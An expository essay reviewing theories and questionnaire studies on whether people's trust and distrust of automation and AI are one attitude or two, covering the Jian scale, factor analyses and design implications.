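# Trust and distrust in automation: whether they are separate attitudes and whether different design changes affect each

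## Trust, distrust and reliance: the terms and the question

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide whether to leave a task to a machine. It began with aircraft, factories and military systems and now covers chatbots and other AI. Most studies treat distrust as another name for low trust. A minority of researchers think trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and that a person can hold both towards the same system.

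A person might use a chatbot to write birthday poems for her friends and send them with few changes. She might also use it to suggest references for her essays, but look up every one because some of the earlier ones did not exist. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) points out that chatbots are known to fabricate entire quotations and references. If a survey asks her to rate her trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7, she has no good answer. A 6 would not reflect the hours she spends checking references, a 2 would not reflect how readily she uses the poems, and a 4 would wrongly suggest that she is lukewarm about the chatbot.

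### An attitude and a behaviour

The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), on which much later work on AI builds. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The term applies only where there is some risk. The chatbot user does trust the system with poems, because a bad one would embarrass her a little. If she read them once for fun and deleted them, the question of trust would hardly arise.

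Distrust is the expectation that a system will fail, mislead or harm. Some papers call this "mistrust". Lee and See use "distrust" to mean any trust that falls short of what the system can do, so readers who go from their review to newer papers can easily confuse the two senses.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See place trust in a chain that they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the system shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention becomes action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often don't permit it. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Peters and Visser cite a 1994 study by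 Lee and Moray in which operators left the automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A novice may therefore use a system that an expert ignores, even if both have the same moderate trust in it.

People also rely on systems they do not trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them distrust the output's accuracy but use the tools or plan to. This is not irrational, since an employer may require the tool, or a flawed draft may still save time.

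Some of the confusion in the literature comes from definitions that blur the line between trust and reliance. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that research on trust between people usually defines trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable, whereas automation research prefers to define it as an *attitude*. Willingness is closer to action than an attitude is, so a study that defines trust as willingness will tend to find trust and reliance more closely linked.

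### Calibration and warranted distrust

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older papers use the terms "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation.

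Designers have mostly tried to correct both errors through calibration, the match between a person's trust or distrust and how well the system performs. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability, with good calibration along the diagonal. They also describe the functional specificity of trust, which is low when a person has one level of trust for the whole system and high when they have a different level for each function. The chatbot user's trust is highly specific, with one level for verse and another for references.

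Trust can match a system's performance by accident, so Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what causes the trust. They assess trust relative to a "contract", a particular thing the user expects of the system, such as correct predictions or the protection of private data. Trust in a contract is warranted if the system's actual ability to fulfil it causes the trust. In their example, a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Her trust is unwarranted because she would still trust the model if it got worse. Her trust may still match the model's performance, since firms with large budgets tend to pay for both good models and good interfaces.

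Researchers can therefore measure trust, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The warranted part of trust is the amount by which it changes.

Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's real faults cause it. The woman who checks references has warranted distrust, since she would relax in time if the chatbot stopped inventing them. Someone who avoids the same chatbot because the company's name annoys him has unwarranted distrust. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want users of a flawed system to have warranted distrust, since people who know where a tool fails can keep using it elsewhere. A designer who tries only to minimise distrust will remove the warranted kind along with the unwarranted.

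### One scale or two

On the one-dimensional view, trust and distrust are the two ends of a single scale. The organisational researchers Schoorman, Mayer and Davis put it flatly in 2007: "a complete lack of trust and distrust are the same thing". Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, in *Trust and distrust*, quote the line as a summary of the majority position. On the two-dimensional view there are two scales, each running from low to high, and a person has a place on both. That gives four combinations, in a grid that goes back to a 1998 paper by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies on trust at work. With users of AI in the cells it looks like this:

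| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | An office worker has used one translation tool for two years and sends routine emails without rereading them. | A programmer has an assistant draft most of her code because it saves hours, and tests every draft because she expects hidden bugs. |
| Low trust | A retired teacher has heard of chatbots, has never tried one, and has no idea whether it would do him any good or any harm. | A lawyer found invented cases in a chatbot's draft and expects more of them in the next. |

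A single scale most easily confuses the two people in the bottom row. Neither would say "I trust it", but the teacher has no basis for a judgement, while the lawyer has one that has made him suspicious. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish distrust, which involves a belief, from the mere absence of trust, which is the lack of one. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, place new acquaintances in the teacher's cell because they also lack a basis for judgement, and expect them to leave it as they learn more about each other. Survey headlines rarely separate the two groups. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 46% of people worldwide are willing to trust AI systems. The other 54% could be mostly people like the teacher or mostly people like the lawyer, and a government or company would want to know which.

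The programmer's cell is the disputed one. Lewicki and colleagues illustrate it with Italian political journalists, who must build trust with politicians to get information but verify what they hear before printing it. They argue that such mixtures are normal in any relationship with many sides, and that the proper answer to "do you trust him?" is "to do what?". But that answer also supports the view that trust and distrust lie on a single scale. If the chatbot user trusts the system with poems but not with references, she may have a different position on that scale for each task. The programmer is a harder case for this view because her hope and her suspicion concern the same piece of code.

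Saunders and colleagues looked for people in each cell. They interviewed employees of two British local authorities that were reorganising, and asked each to sort 49 cards naming feelings by how strongly they felt them about the changes. The cards included "trusting" and "distrustful". The researchers excluded eight people who had more than one party in mind, leaving 56. Ten felt strong trust and no distrust, seven felt strong distrust and no trust, and eleven felt neither. Another 27 felt one of the two weakly and the other not at all. Only one person felt both, and only "to some extent".

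Almost no one fell into the programmer's cell, which counts against the view that mixed feelings are the norm. But one card per attitude is a crude measure, and people may avoid picking two words that sound like opposites. The eleven who felt neither trust nor distrust are hard to reconcile with a strict either/or view, but a single scale with a neutral middle could accommodate them.

### Three tests

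"Separate attitudes" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of the others.

One is a matter of measurement. Researchers have people rate statements expressing trust and statements expressing distrust, as in the Jian scale, the most common questionnaire in the field. They then apply factor analysis, a statistical method that uses the correlations among the answers to infer how many underlying attitudes explain them. If distrust is only low trust, everyone who agrees that a system is dependable should disagree, about as strongly, that it is deceptive, and one factor will explain the answers. If the two sets of answers don't mirror each other in this way, two factors are needed.

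Another question is whether anything changes one attitude without changing the other. For example, an invented reference might raise the chatbot user's distrust without affecting her pleasure in the poems, and a better poem might not ease her worry about the references.

The last concerns effects on behaviour. Trust may determine whether people use a system, and distrust how closely they monitor it, but few studies have been designed to test this. A 2006 study of online banking was one of the early ones to measure both attitudes, but Peters and Visser criticise it for linking both to the same outcome, the intention to use the service. The study's researchers suggested afterwards that monitoring would have been a more plausible outcome for distrust. Even monitoring is an uncertain sign of distrust, because nine of the ten strongly trusting employees in the card study also called themselves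 vigilant. One of them explained, "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure".

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next. Answers to trust and distrust questions may separate in a factor analysis only because people respond differently to negatively worded sentences. Or they may reflect two real attitudes that always change by equal amounts in opposite directions. If every system failure lowers trust as much as it raises distrust, a designer can ignore the distrust score.

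Different design changes can seem to affect trust and distrust separately even if the two are opposite ends of a single scale. For example, a security fix might reassure people near the bottom of the scale, while a clever new feature impresses people near the top. An experimenter would then find that security "reduces distrust" and features "build trust", and might wrongly conclude that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

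Behaviour is a rough guide to what people think. The teacher and the lawyer avoid the chatbot for different reasons, but their usage logs would look identical. A single attitude could also produce different behaviours, if people start checking a system when their trust drops a little and abandon it when their trust drops a lot.

Whether trust and distrust are one scale or two affects what designers can expect from a change. For example, a company's staff might avoid a new assistant because they believe it leaks their documents, so the company moves it onto its own servers and shows them proof. If trust and distrust are one scale, reducing distrust increases trust, and use should rise. If they are separate, the staff may now have low distrust but still have low trust, so they no longer fear the assistant but see no reason to use it.

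The opposite problem, overreliance, raises the same issue. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user who cannot tell good answers from bad accepts 90% of them. She accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. If a warning then lowers her trust in all the answers equally, so that she accepts only 60%, she accepts 12 wrong answers but rejects 32 right ones. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point without the numbers. It argues that lower trust means less reliance of every kind, and that the user needs to be able to spot reasons not to rely in the particular case. The paper takes this as a reason to study distrust in its own right. The argument is weaker than it looks, because even if trust and distrust were two ends of a single scale, a user could do just as well if her trust was specific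 enough, high for one answer and low for the next. Whether there is one scale or two, a score for overall trust would miss her skill. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, concludes that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on the right answers, and that researchers have to observe, case by case, which advice people accept.

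## The theoretical arguments for two attitudes and for one

Sociologists and management researchers argued about distrust long before anyone measured users' distrust of machines. In *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) trace the first systematic discussion of distrust in the social sciences to the early 1960s, but they found only 68 papers on it in 15 leading management journals between 1960 and 2013. Most of the arguments AI researchers now use come from this small literature about employers, suppliers and politicians.

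### Luhmann on what distrust does

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose work on trust appeared in English in 1979, started from the premise that nobody can plan for everything other people might do. For example, a baker who orders flour from a mill might receive it late, mouldy, or not at all. If she trusts the miller, she sets these outcomes aside and plans her week as though the flour will arrive. If she distrusts him, she treats a bad outcome as likely and protects herself against it. Either way she has fewer possibilities to consider, so Luhmann called distrust a "functional equivalent" of trust.

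Distrust takes more effort than trust because it simplifies life only when combined with a protective strategy, whereas trust does so by itself. McKnight and Chervany (2001), in *While Trust is Cool and Collected, Distrust is Fiery and Frenzied*, list the strategies Luhmann identified: treating the partner as an enemy, building up large emergency reserves, or giving up the need the partner was supposed to meet. A baker who distrusts her flour supplier, for example, could stockpile flour or stop baking bread. Luhmann thought that such strategies give distrust an "emotionally tense and often frantic character".

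On this account, distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone with no opinion of the miller would not fill a cellar. Some laboratory work fits this idea. Peters and Visser cite experiments by Posten and Gino in which people in a distrustful state remembered more than people in a trusting state or a control group. The proposed explanation is that trust draws attention to similarities between things and distrust to differences.

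But functional equivalence is a poor argument for two scales, because two means to the same end are often substitutes. A baker who is sure of the miller has no reason to stockpile flour. Saunders and colleagues note that if trust and distrust are opposites and functional equivalents, they will probably not coexist in one relationship. Luhmann himself wrote that the two "can be increased side by side", and he thought that impersonal procedures which build in distrust could make trust easier. For example, an auditor's job is to be suspicious of the accounts, which allows investors to trust them, though in this case the distrust and the trust belong to different people.

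Guo and colleagues derive a testable prediction from Luhmann's account, that trusting people should tend to miss real betrayals and distrusting people should tend to see betrayals that did not happen. If the attitudes are separate, making someone less trusting should reduce the first error more than it increases the second. On a single scale, the second error would increase as much as the first decreased, as it did for the chatbot user who became warier of both right and wrong answers after a warning.

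### Values, facets and feelings

In 1993 the organisational researchers Sitkin and Roth tried to explain why legal safeguards, such as contracts and formal procedures, often fail to restore trust. They thought trust and distrust concern different things. As McKnight and Chervany quote them, trust is a belief in someone's competence at a specific task, while distrust is the belief that the person's values or motives will lead them "to approach all situations in an unacceptable ...".

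A contract can address problems of competence or reliability. If a miller often delivers flour late to a baker, a penalty for each late day gives him a reason to be punctual. But if the baker thinks he will cheat whenever he can, that penalty does not stop him from delivering short weight or bad flour, and a longer contract would still omit any form of cheating she failed to foresee. Guo and colleagues cite later work by Sitkin and Stickel on how controls that do not suit the task can set off an escalating cycle of distrust.

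This argument has the most direct consequences for design, because it implies that each attitude needs its own remedy. However, its conclusion depends largely on how the terms are defined. Nobody denies that people can judge skill and honesty separately, and someone who believes in a single scale can accept everything about the miller by scoring him once for skill and once for honesty. Sitkin and Roth reach two attitudes by using "trust" for one of these judgements and "distrust" for the other.

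Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities*, define trust as confident positive expectations about another person's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones, so both can concern the same conduct. Someone with low trust in a colleague has no hope or faith in him and hesitates to depend on him, while someone with high distrust fears him and keeps watch. A person can lose hope that a colleague will help with a project without starting to fear that he will sabotage it.

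They suggest that trust mixed with distrust may even be "the most prevalent" condition in many-sided working relationships, and compare it to liking and disliking the same person. Research on attitudes gives this some support. In *Distrust in (X)AI*, which extended the debate to explainable AI, Scharowski and Perrig (2023) give the example of smokers trying to quit, who may have positive and negative feelings about cigarettes at the same time.

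McKnight and Chervany distinguish trust from distrust mainly by emotion. They describe trust as calm and distrust as intense and tied to the human survival instinct. A customer with low trust in an online shop may just not want to buy there, while a customer who distrusts it suspects its intentions. McKnight and Chervany argue that if customers stay away because of distrust, the usual advice on building trust will not bring them in.

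Trust and distrust probably do feel different, but that is weak evidence that they lie on two separate scales. Most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning it, even though both change the same bank balance. A single attitude could also feel calm at the trusting end and agitated at the distrusting end.

### The case for one attitude

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis answered these arguments in 2007 in defense of their 1995 model. The model defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This trust depends partly on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to acceptable principles).

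Schoorman and his co-authors first object that distrust is redundant as a separate attitude. McKnight and Chervany had written that most theorists now regard trust and distrust as "separate constructs that are the opposites of each other". Their models of the two match almost term by term. "Faith in humanity" in the trust model corresponds to "suspicion of humanity" in the distrust model, and both models include the same four beliefs about the other party. Schoorman and his co-authors replied that if the two are opposites, "there is little added value in treating them as separate constructs".

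According to Scharowski and Perrig, they also objected that researchers who claimed to study distrust had merely reversed the scoring of trust measures. If respondents say whether a manager is honest in one item and whether he is dishonest in another, calling the second answer "distrust" adds no information.

Third, they accept that relationships can mix trust and distrust, but explain this differently, arguing that trust is specific to a domain. Someone may trust a colleague to produce excellent research but keep him away from senior executives because his presentations are very disorganised. They think that having both strong trust and strong distrust towards someone *in general* would be unlikely and could not last.

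The redundancy argument works only if the level of one attitude fixes the level of the other, and opposites such as assets and debts don't always behave like that. A household with $10,000 in the bank and no debts has the same net worth as a household with a $310,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage, but only the second is in trouble if house prices fall. A lender who looked only at net worth would miss this. So defining distrust as the opposite of trust doesn't settle whether a second score is useful. That depends on whether people's trust and distrust really vary separately, as assets and debts can. Those who want two scores need to show this, and they have been slow to do so. Peters and Visser cite a complaint by Vaske, who reviewed the organisational debate, that work on the two-dimensional view mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of providing evidence.

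The one-dimensional view is also more flexible than its critics tend to allow. Guo and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. In the first, any loss of trust is a gain in distrust. In the second, which they illustrate with work by Ullmann-Margalit, a neutral zone lies between the two, so distrust can fall without producing trust if a person moves from suspicion to neutrality and stops there. The company that moved its assistant onto its own servers could end up with staff who neither fear the assistant nor want it, and a single scale would still describe their attitude.

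The most popular argument for two attitudes is that removing a reason for distrust need not create trust. A single scale with a neutral zone between distrust and trust also allows for this, which weakens the argument. But such a scale cannot represent strong trust and strong distrust towards the same thing at the same time, so the theoretical dispute depends largely on whether people ever feel both at once.

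### Two tasks or two attitudes?

Most of the examples offered for two dimensions are unconvincing, because one score per task is enough to describe them, as it was for the chatbot user's poems and references. Moody, Galletta and Lowry (2010), in *Unifying Conflicting Models of Trust and Distrust*, describe a man who trusts his accountant to file his tax return but not to pick his shares or babysit his daughter. Scharowski and Perrig suggest that a user might trust ChatGPT to write an email and distrust it to write code. Schoorman and his co-authors use the same kind of case, the colleague with the shambolic presentations, to defend one dimension.

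Guo and colleagues list three ways trust and distrust may coexist in a relationship between firms. A firm may trust a partner's integrity but not its competence, its accountants may trust the partner while its sales team does not, or it may distrust the partner at first and trust it later. All three can occur without any one person holding both attitudes toward the same thing at the same time.

Defenders of two attitudes can object that what a person trusts can always be divided further. If a programmer both trusts and distrusts an assistant's code, someone can always say that her trust is about saving time and her distrust is about bugs. If every mixture of trust and distrust is treated as attitudes toward two different things, no observation could count against the single scale. A reasonable place to stop dividing is the decision the person faces, which here is whether to accept this draft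 of the code.

McKnight and Chervany give an example in which both attitudes would concern the same shop and the same order. A customer trusts an online shop to send her order, but also looks for a phone number in case it doesn't. Her precaution may reflect what she stands to lose more than any suspicion of the shop, just as passengers wear seat belts even with drivers they trust.

A better argument for two attitudes starts from the expectations themselves. If a piece of code can only work or fail, a programmer who gives it a 70% chance of working must give it a 30% chance of failing, so one number covers both expectations. If the code can also be useless but harmless, she needs two numbers, because she might give help and harm a 10% chance each, or 45% each. The same code can also both help and harm. She may be 90% sure that it will save her three hours and 90% sure that it contains a security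 hole, and neither expectation follows from the other.

Schoorman and his co-authors could accept all this and still keep their single scale, because they define trust as a willingness, and the programmer can hardly be both willing and unwilling to accept the draft. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies define trust and distrust as expectations, and she can expect both benefit and harm from it. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the definitions. If distrust means expecting failure or harm, the two-dimensional view is at least coherent, though it is still unclear how many people hold both expectations at once, as the programmer does.

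*The Same or Different?* found no evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes within a single activity, a trust game in which players decide how far to rely on each other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet either trusting or distrusting behaviour over several rounds. Participants' ratings of trust and distrust correlated strongly, and the treatment affected both by comparable amounts, so the researchers concluded that the two form one continuum. However, the treatment gave each participant mostly one kind of evidence, which left little reason for anyone to become ambivalent. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that trust and distrust don't routinely diverge than that they can't.

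### Positions in between

Some researchers keep a single scale but divide it into more regions. Marsh and Dibben, who developed ideas about trust for computer systems, distinguish trust, distrust, untrust and mistrust (summarised in Khanjanianpak and Lin, 2026, *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*). Someone who distrusts another party expects it to act against her interests. "Untrust" means having some trust, but too little to cooperate. "Mistrust", in their usage, means a change in the relationship, for instance after a betrayal.

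Later work by Kawabe and colleagues adds a second dimension to this scheme. Let τ be a person's trust and δ her distrust, each between 0 and 1. Two quantities then describe her attitude:

T = τ − δ  and  U = τ + δ − 1

T is her net trust, and U measures how far trust and distrust conflict. On the strict one-dimensional view, δ is always 1 − τ, so U is always zero and can be ignored. If the programmer from the four-way grid has trust of 0.8 and distrust of 0.6, and the retired teacher has trust of 0.3 and distrust of 0.1, both have net trust of 0.2. If cooperation requires net trust of 0.5, both are in a state of untrust. But U is 0.4 for the programmer and −0.6 for the teacher, so Kawabe and colleagues call the first kind of untrust confused and the second ignorant.

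Khanjanianpak and Lin used these quantities in a simulation where people adopt a neighbour's beliefs only if T is high enough and U is low enough. The correlation between trust and distrust strongly affected whether the simulated group reached consensus or split into camps. The simulation assumes that people have both attitudes, so it can only show why a second score would matter if they do. The threshold rule is also a crude model of reliance, since a real programmer may use a draft and still test it.

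Moody and colleagues propose a different compromise, the unified trust-distrust model. In this model, a buyer holds three beliefs about a seller, concerning its ability, goodwill and dependability. Each belief runs on one scale from negative to positive, because people do not normally believe and disbelieve the same thing. Trust consists of the positive beliefs and distrust of the negative ones, so a buyer who thinks a shop is competent but dishonest both trusts and distrusts it. The three beliefs combine into "net trusting beliefs", which affect the buyer's intention to buy.

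The model is closer to the one-dimensional view than Moody and colleagues acknowledge. They say they accept two dimensions, but they describe three ordinary scales and call the lower half of each "distrust". Their prediction about ambivalence is more useful. A shop that seems mediocre in every respect may get the same net score as one that seems highly competent but dishonest. Moody and colleagues expect buyers to be more ambivalent about the second shop, and expect ambivalence to weaken the link between the net score and the intention to buy. They did not test this prediction.

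### Machines and their makers

Research on automation adopted the single scale without much debate of its own. According to Peters and Visser, the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman influenced the main reviews of trust in automation, including Lee and See's, and research on explainable AI then built on those reviews. When Scharowski and Perrig searched a large library of computing papers in February 2023, they found 280 results for trust in connection with AI and six for distrust.

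Some arguments for two attitudes apply easily to machines. Software can be useful and harmful at once, as the draft with the security hole shows, and a user can protect herself against its errors much as the baker protects herself against the miller. The arguments from motives are harder to apply. Guo and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin, who pointed out that people who doubt a partner's competence but not his intentions usually say they lack trust in him, and speak of distrust when they doubt his intentions. A pocket calculator has no intentions, so in Hardin's usage nobody could distrust it, however often it was wrong. Sitkin and Roth's definitions lead to the same result, because a faulty calculator has no values to object to.

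Trust in a machine can also depend on the motives of the people who make and sell it. Hoff and Bashir, in a review that Peters and Visser cite, match a person's ability with a machine's performance, and benevolence and integrity with its process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). A driver may think that a navigation app calculates routes very well and still suspect that the company sends her past restaurants that pay it to do so.

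The objection about different tasks applies here too, since the driver might trust the software and distrust the firm. But if the firm's motives affect the route, both her confidence and her suspicion are about that route. Her confidence in the app's ability can also affect her suspicion. In early work that Guo and colleagues describe, the psychologist Morton Deutsch held that suspicion depends on what a person thinks her partner wants and how capable she thinks he is of getting it. When an app gets better at predicting traffic and habits, it becomes more useful to a driver who thinks well of the company, but a driver who thinks the company wants to influence where she goes has more reason to worry.

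Suspicion of a maker should also spread further than doubts about a product. A driver whose navigation app sends her the wrong way has reason to doubt its maps, but if she believes the company sells its users' attention, she has reason to doubt everything it makes. Better accuracy figures would do little to change that belief and, if Deutsch was right, could strengthen it.

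## How questionnaires came to give two scores

To find out whether people's trust and distrust vary separately, researchers had to measure both. They already had a questionnaire that could do this, although its developers had concluded that one score was enough.

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the Jian scale for the US Air Force. They noted that earlier questionnaires had assumed that trust and distrust are opposites, and wanted to test this. One of the researchers, Colin Drury, had worked on a study of sitting which found that comfort and discomfort involve quite different things.

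### From words to twelve items

The team first asked seven graduate students in linguistics or English to judge whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which yielded 38 more words. The team dropped many of the words that most students found irrelevant or that the students disagreed about, such as "assertion", and kept 96.

Next, 120 people at the university rated how the 96 words related to either trust or distrust, but not both, on a 7-point scale from "negatively related" to "positively related". The researchers averaged the ratings for each word and found that words with high ratings for trust had low ratings for distrust. When people rated the words with automated systems in mind, the correlation between the two sets of averages was −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They concluded that trust and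 distrust lie on one dimension and don't need separate questionnaires.

But this correlation comes from ratings of words. Nobody in the study rated an actual machine, so the result could not show whether someone can trust and distrust the same one. If people rated "savings", "shares", "mortgage" and "overdraft" for how closely each relates to wealth and to debt, the two sets of ratings would also be almost perfect opposites, yet many households have both savings and a mortgage.

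In the last step, 30 people rated how similar 30 of the words were to one another, comparing all 435 pairs. A cluster analysis, which groups items that people consider alike, produced one large cluster of trust words and one of distrust words, with 12 smaller groups inside them. Each smaller group became a statement. For example, "sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

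The first five statements express distrust, describing the system as deceptive, underhanded or harmful, or the user as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity with the system. Users rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales (2025) note that the team tested words but published statements, and never reported how it turned the words into statements. They also suspect that the word groups behind the items come from the ratings of trust between people. The 1998 report supports this suspicion, because it lists the groups beside the 12 items in the exact order of its diagram for trust between people, not the order of its diagram for machines. The mix-up may matter little, since the diagrams are similar,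 but it might help explain why a questionnaire about machines includes an item on whether they are underhanded.

### One total or two scores

Under the original scoring rule, as Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, describe it, researchers reverse the five distrust answers and add up all 12. If x₁ is the answer to the first item, and so on:

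Total = (8 − x₁) + … + (8 − x₅) + x₆ + … + x₁₂

The total runs from 12 to 84. Suppose the questionnaire is filled in by the programmer who relies on her coding assistant but expects hidden bugs, and by a colleague who has opened the same assistant a few times and has no strong views about it.

| | Programmer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the five distrust items | 6 each | 2 each |
| The same answers reversed | 2 each, sum 10 | 6 each, sum 30 |
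| Answers to the seven trust items | six 6s and a 5, sum 41 | 3 each, sum 21 |
| Total | 51 | 51 |
| Average distrust, not reversed | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Average trust | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The totals are identical, although the two people agree on almost nothing. A study that reported only totals would treat them as equally trusting.

The trouble arises partly because the answers start at "not at all". Someone who answers "not at all" to "The system is deceptive" may have good evidence that it is honest, or may never have thought about it. Reverse scoring gives 7 points in both cases. A person who marked 1 ("not at all") on all 12 items, expressing neither trust nor distrust, would score 42, just below the midpoint of 48.

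Some researchers who use the questionnaire reverse the five items and calculate one score, while others leave them unreversed and calculate two, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025).

### How factor analysis compares one attitude with two

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so factor analysis treats it as a hidden quantity that influences several answers at once. In the simplest model, each answer is

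answer = loading × hidden attitude + error

An item's loading is how strongly it reflects the attitude, and its error is everything else that affects the answer, such as mood, misreading or the item's wording. If answers and attitude are standardized, and two items reflect the same attitude, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Two items with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64.

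The correlations among the questionnaire's 12 items can be used to test whether they measure a single attitude. Wright and colleagues published these correlations for 503 completed questionnaires, and four of the items are enough to cast doubt on a single attitude. After reverse scoring, "deceptive" and "underhanded" correlated at 0.76, and "confident" and "security" at 0.77, but the items in the first pair correlated with those in the second at only about 0.35.

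A single attitude behind all four words would not produce these correlations. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" would each need a loading of about 0.87 to match their correlation of 0.76, since 0.87 × 0.87 is 0.76. "Confident" and "security" would then need loadings of about 0.4 to match their correlations of about 0.35 with the first two, since 0.87 × 0.4 is 0.35. But with those loadings, "confident" and "security" would correlate with each other at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and their actual correlation is 0.77.

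Assuming two attitudes removes this difficulty. All four items can then have loadings of about 0.87, and the correlation between two items from different pairs is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the attitudes. For that product to be 0.35, the attitudes must correlate at about 0.46.

The one-factor model is the two-factor model with the correlation between the attitudes fixed at 1 (or −1 without reverse scoring). The two-factor model can therefore never fit worse, so researchers use fit indices to judge how much better it fits. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the correlations a model predicts and those in the data. The RMSEA also measures misfit, but penalises models that use extra parameters to reduce it. Both are zero for a perfect model. The CFI measures how far a model improves on one in which no items are related, and a perfect model scores 1. By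 common rules of thumb, a good model has an SRMR of at most 0.08, an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95.

### The first tests

*Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust* (Spain, Bustamante and Bliss, 2008) was the first study to test the Jian scale in this way. According to Wright and colleagues, 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the questionnaire after each of three trials. The researchers compared models with one factor, two unrelated factors and two related factors. The model with two related factors fitted best, which counted against both a single scale and complete independence between trust and distrust.

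Spain and colleagues had at most 180 questionnaires, three from each student, which is a small sample for this kind of analysis. Scharowski and colleagues cite a guideline of 20 observations for each quantity that a model estimates. A two-factor model of 12 items estimates 25 quantities (12 loadings, 12 error terms and one correlation), so it would need 500 questionnaires under that guideline.

In 2023, Perrig and colleagues tested the questionnaire with an AI tool for valuing property. They too needed two factors to get an acceptable fit, and they had to drop two of the 12 items. Scharowski and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, point out that the tool posed little risk and only ever behaved well. Few people would therefore have had a reason to distrust it. If nearly everyone answers "not at all" to the distrust items, those answers can't correlate strongly with anything,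 and they may look separate from trust for that reason alone.

### The Army's pooled data

Wright and colleagues pooled six US Army Research Laboratory studies in which people worked with a software agent to identify targets in a simulated environment and supervised a vehicle driving through it. Only 91 people filled out the 503 questionnaires, and the 27 people in one study filled out 213 of them. To stop a few people from dominating the result, the researchers repeated the analysis with only each person's first questionnaire.

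Neither analysis fixed the number of factors in advance. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a single item would, which is about 8% with 12 items. In the full data, the first factor accounted for 60%, the second for 16% and the third for less than 5%. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 68%, 12% and less than 5%. Both analyses therefore gave two factors, one for the distrust items and one for the trust items, though the first factor was much larger than the second.

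After reverse scoring, the trust and distrust factors correlated at 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 in the smaller set, so people with more trust tended to have less distrust. Squaring these correlations shows that the two attitudes shared 31% and 48% of their variation. If they were strictly opposite ends of one dimension, they would share 100%.

When cleaning the data, the researchers discarded a questionnaire as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. The programmer gave five 6s for distrust and six 6s for trust, so they would have discarded hers. The rule helps remove people who tick one column without reading, but it also assumes that nobody can sincerely feel both strong trust and strong distrust, which the analysis was supposed to help settle. Together with the other checks, it removed 101 of 604 questionnaires.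 Removing people who are high on both attitudes, or low on both, makes trust and distrust look more like opposites, so the two factors emerged despite the rule.

The two-factor model failed Wright and colleagues' own chi-square test in both datasets, although they say it fits well. The test checks whether a model reproduces the correlations exactly, apart from chance. Large samples make failure almost inevitable, but 91 questionnaires is not a large sample. The standard formula also gives an RMSEA of about 0.08 for both datasets, above the usual limit.

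### The largest test

Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the AI behaved well and in the other it behaved badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, everyone filled in the Jian scale, with "AI" in place of "system". This gave 2,970 responses.

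| Fit index | Usual threshold | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

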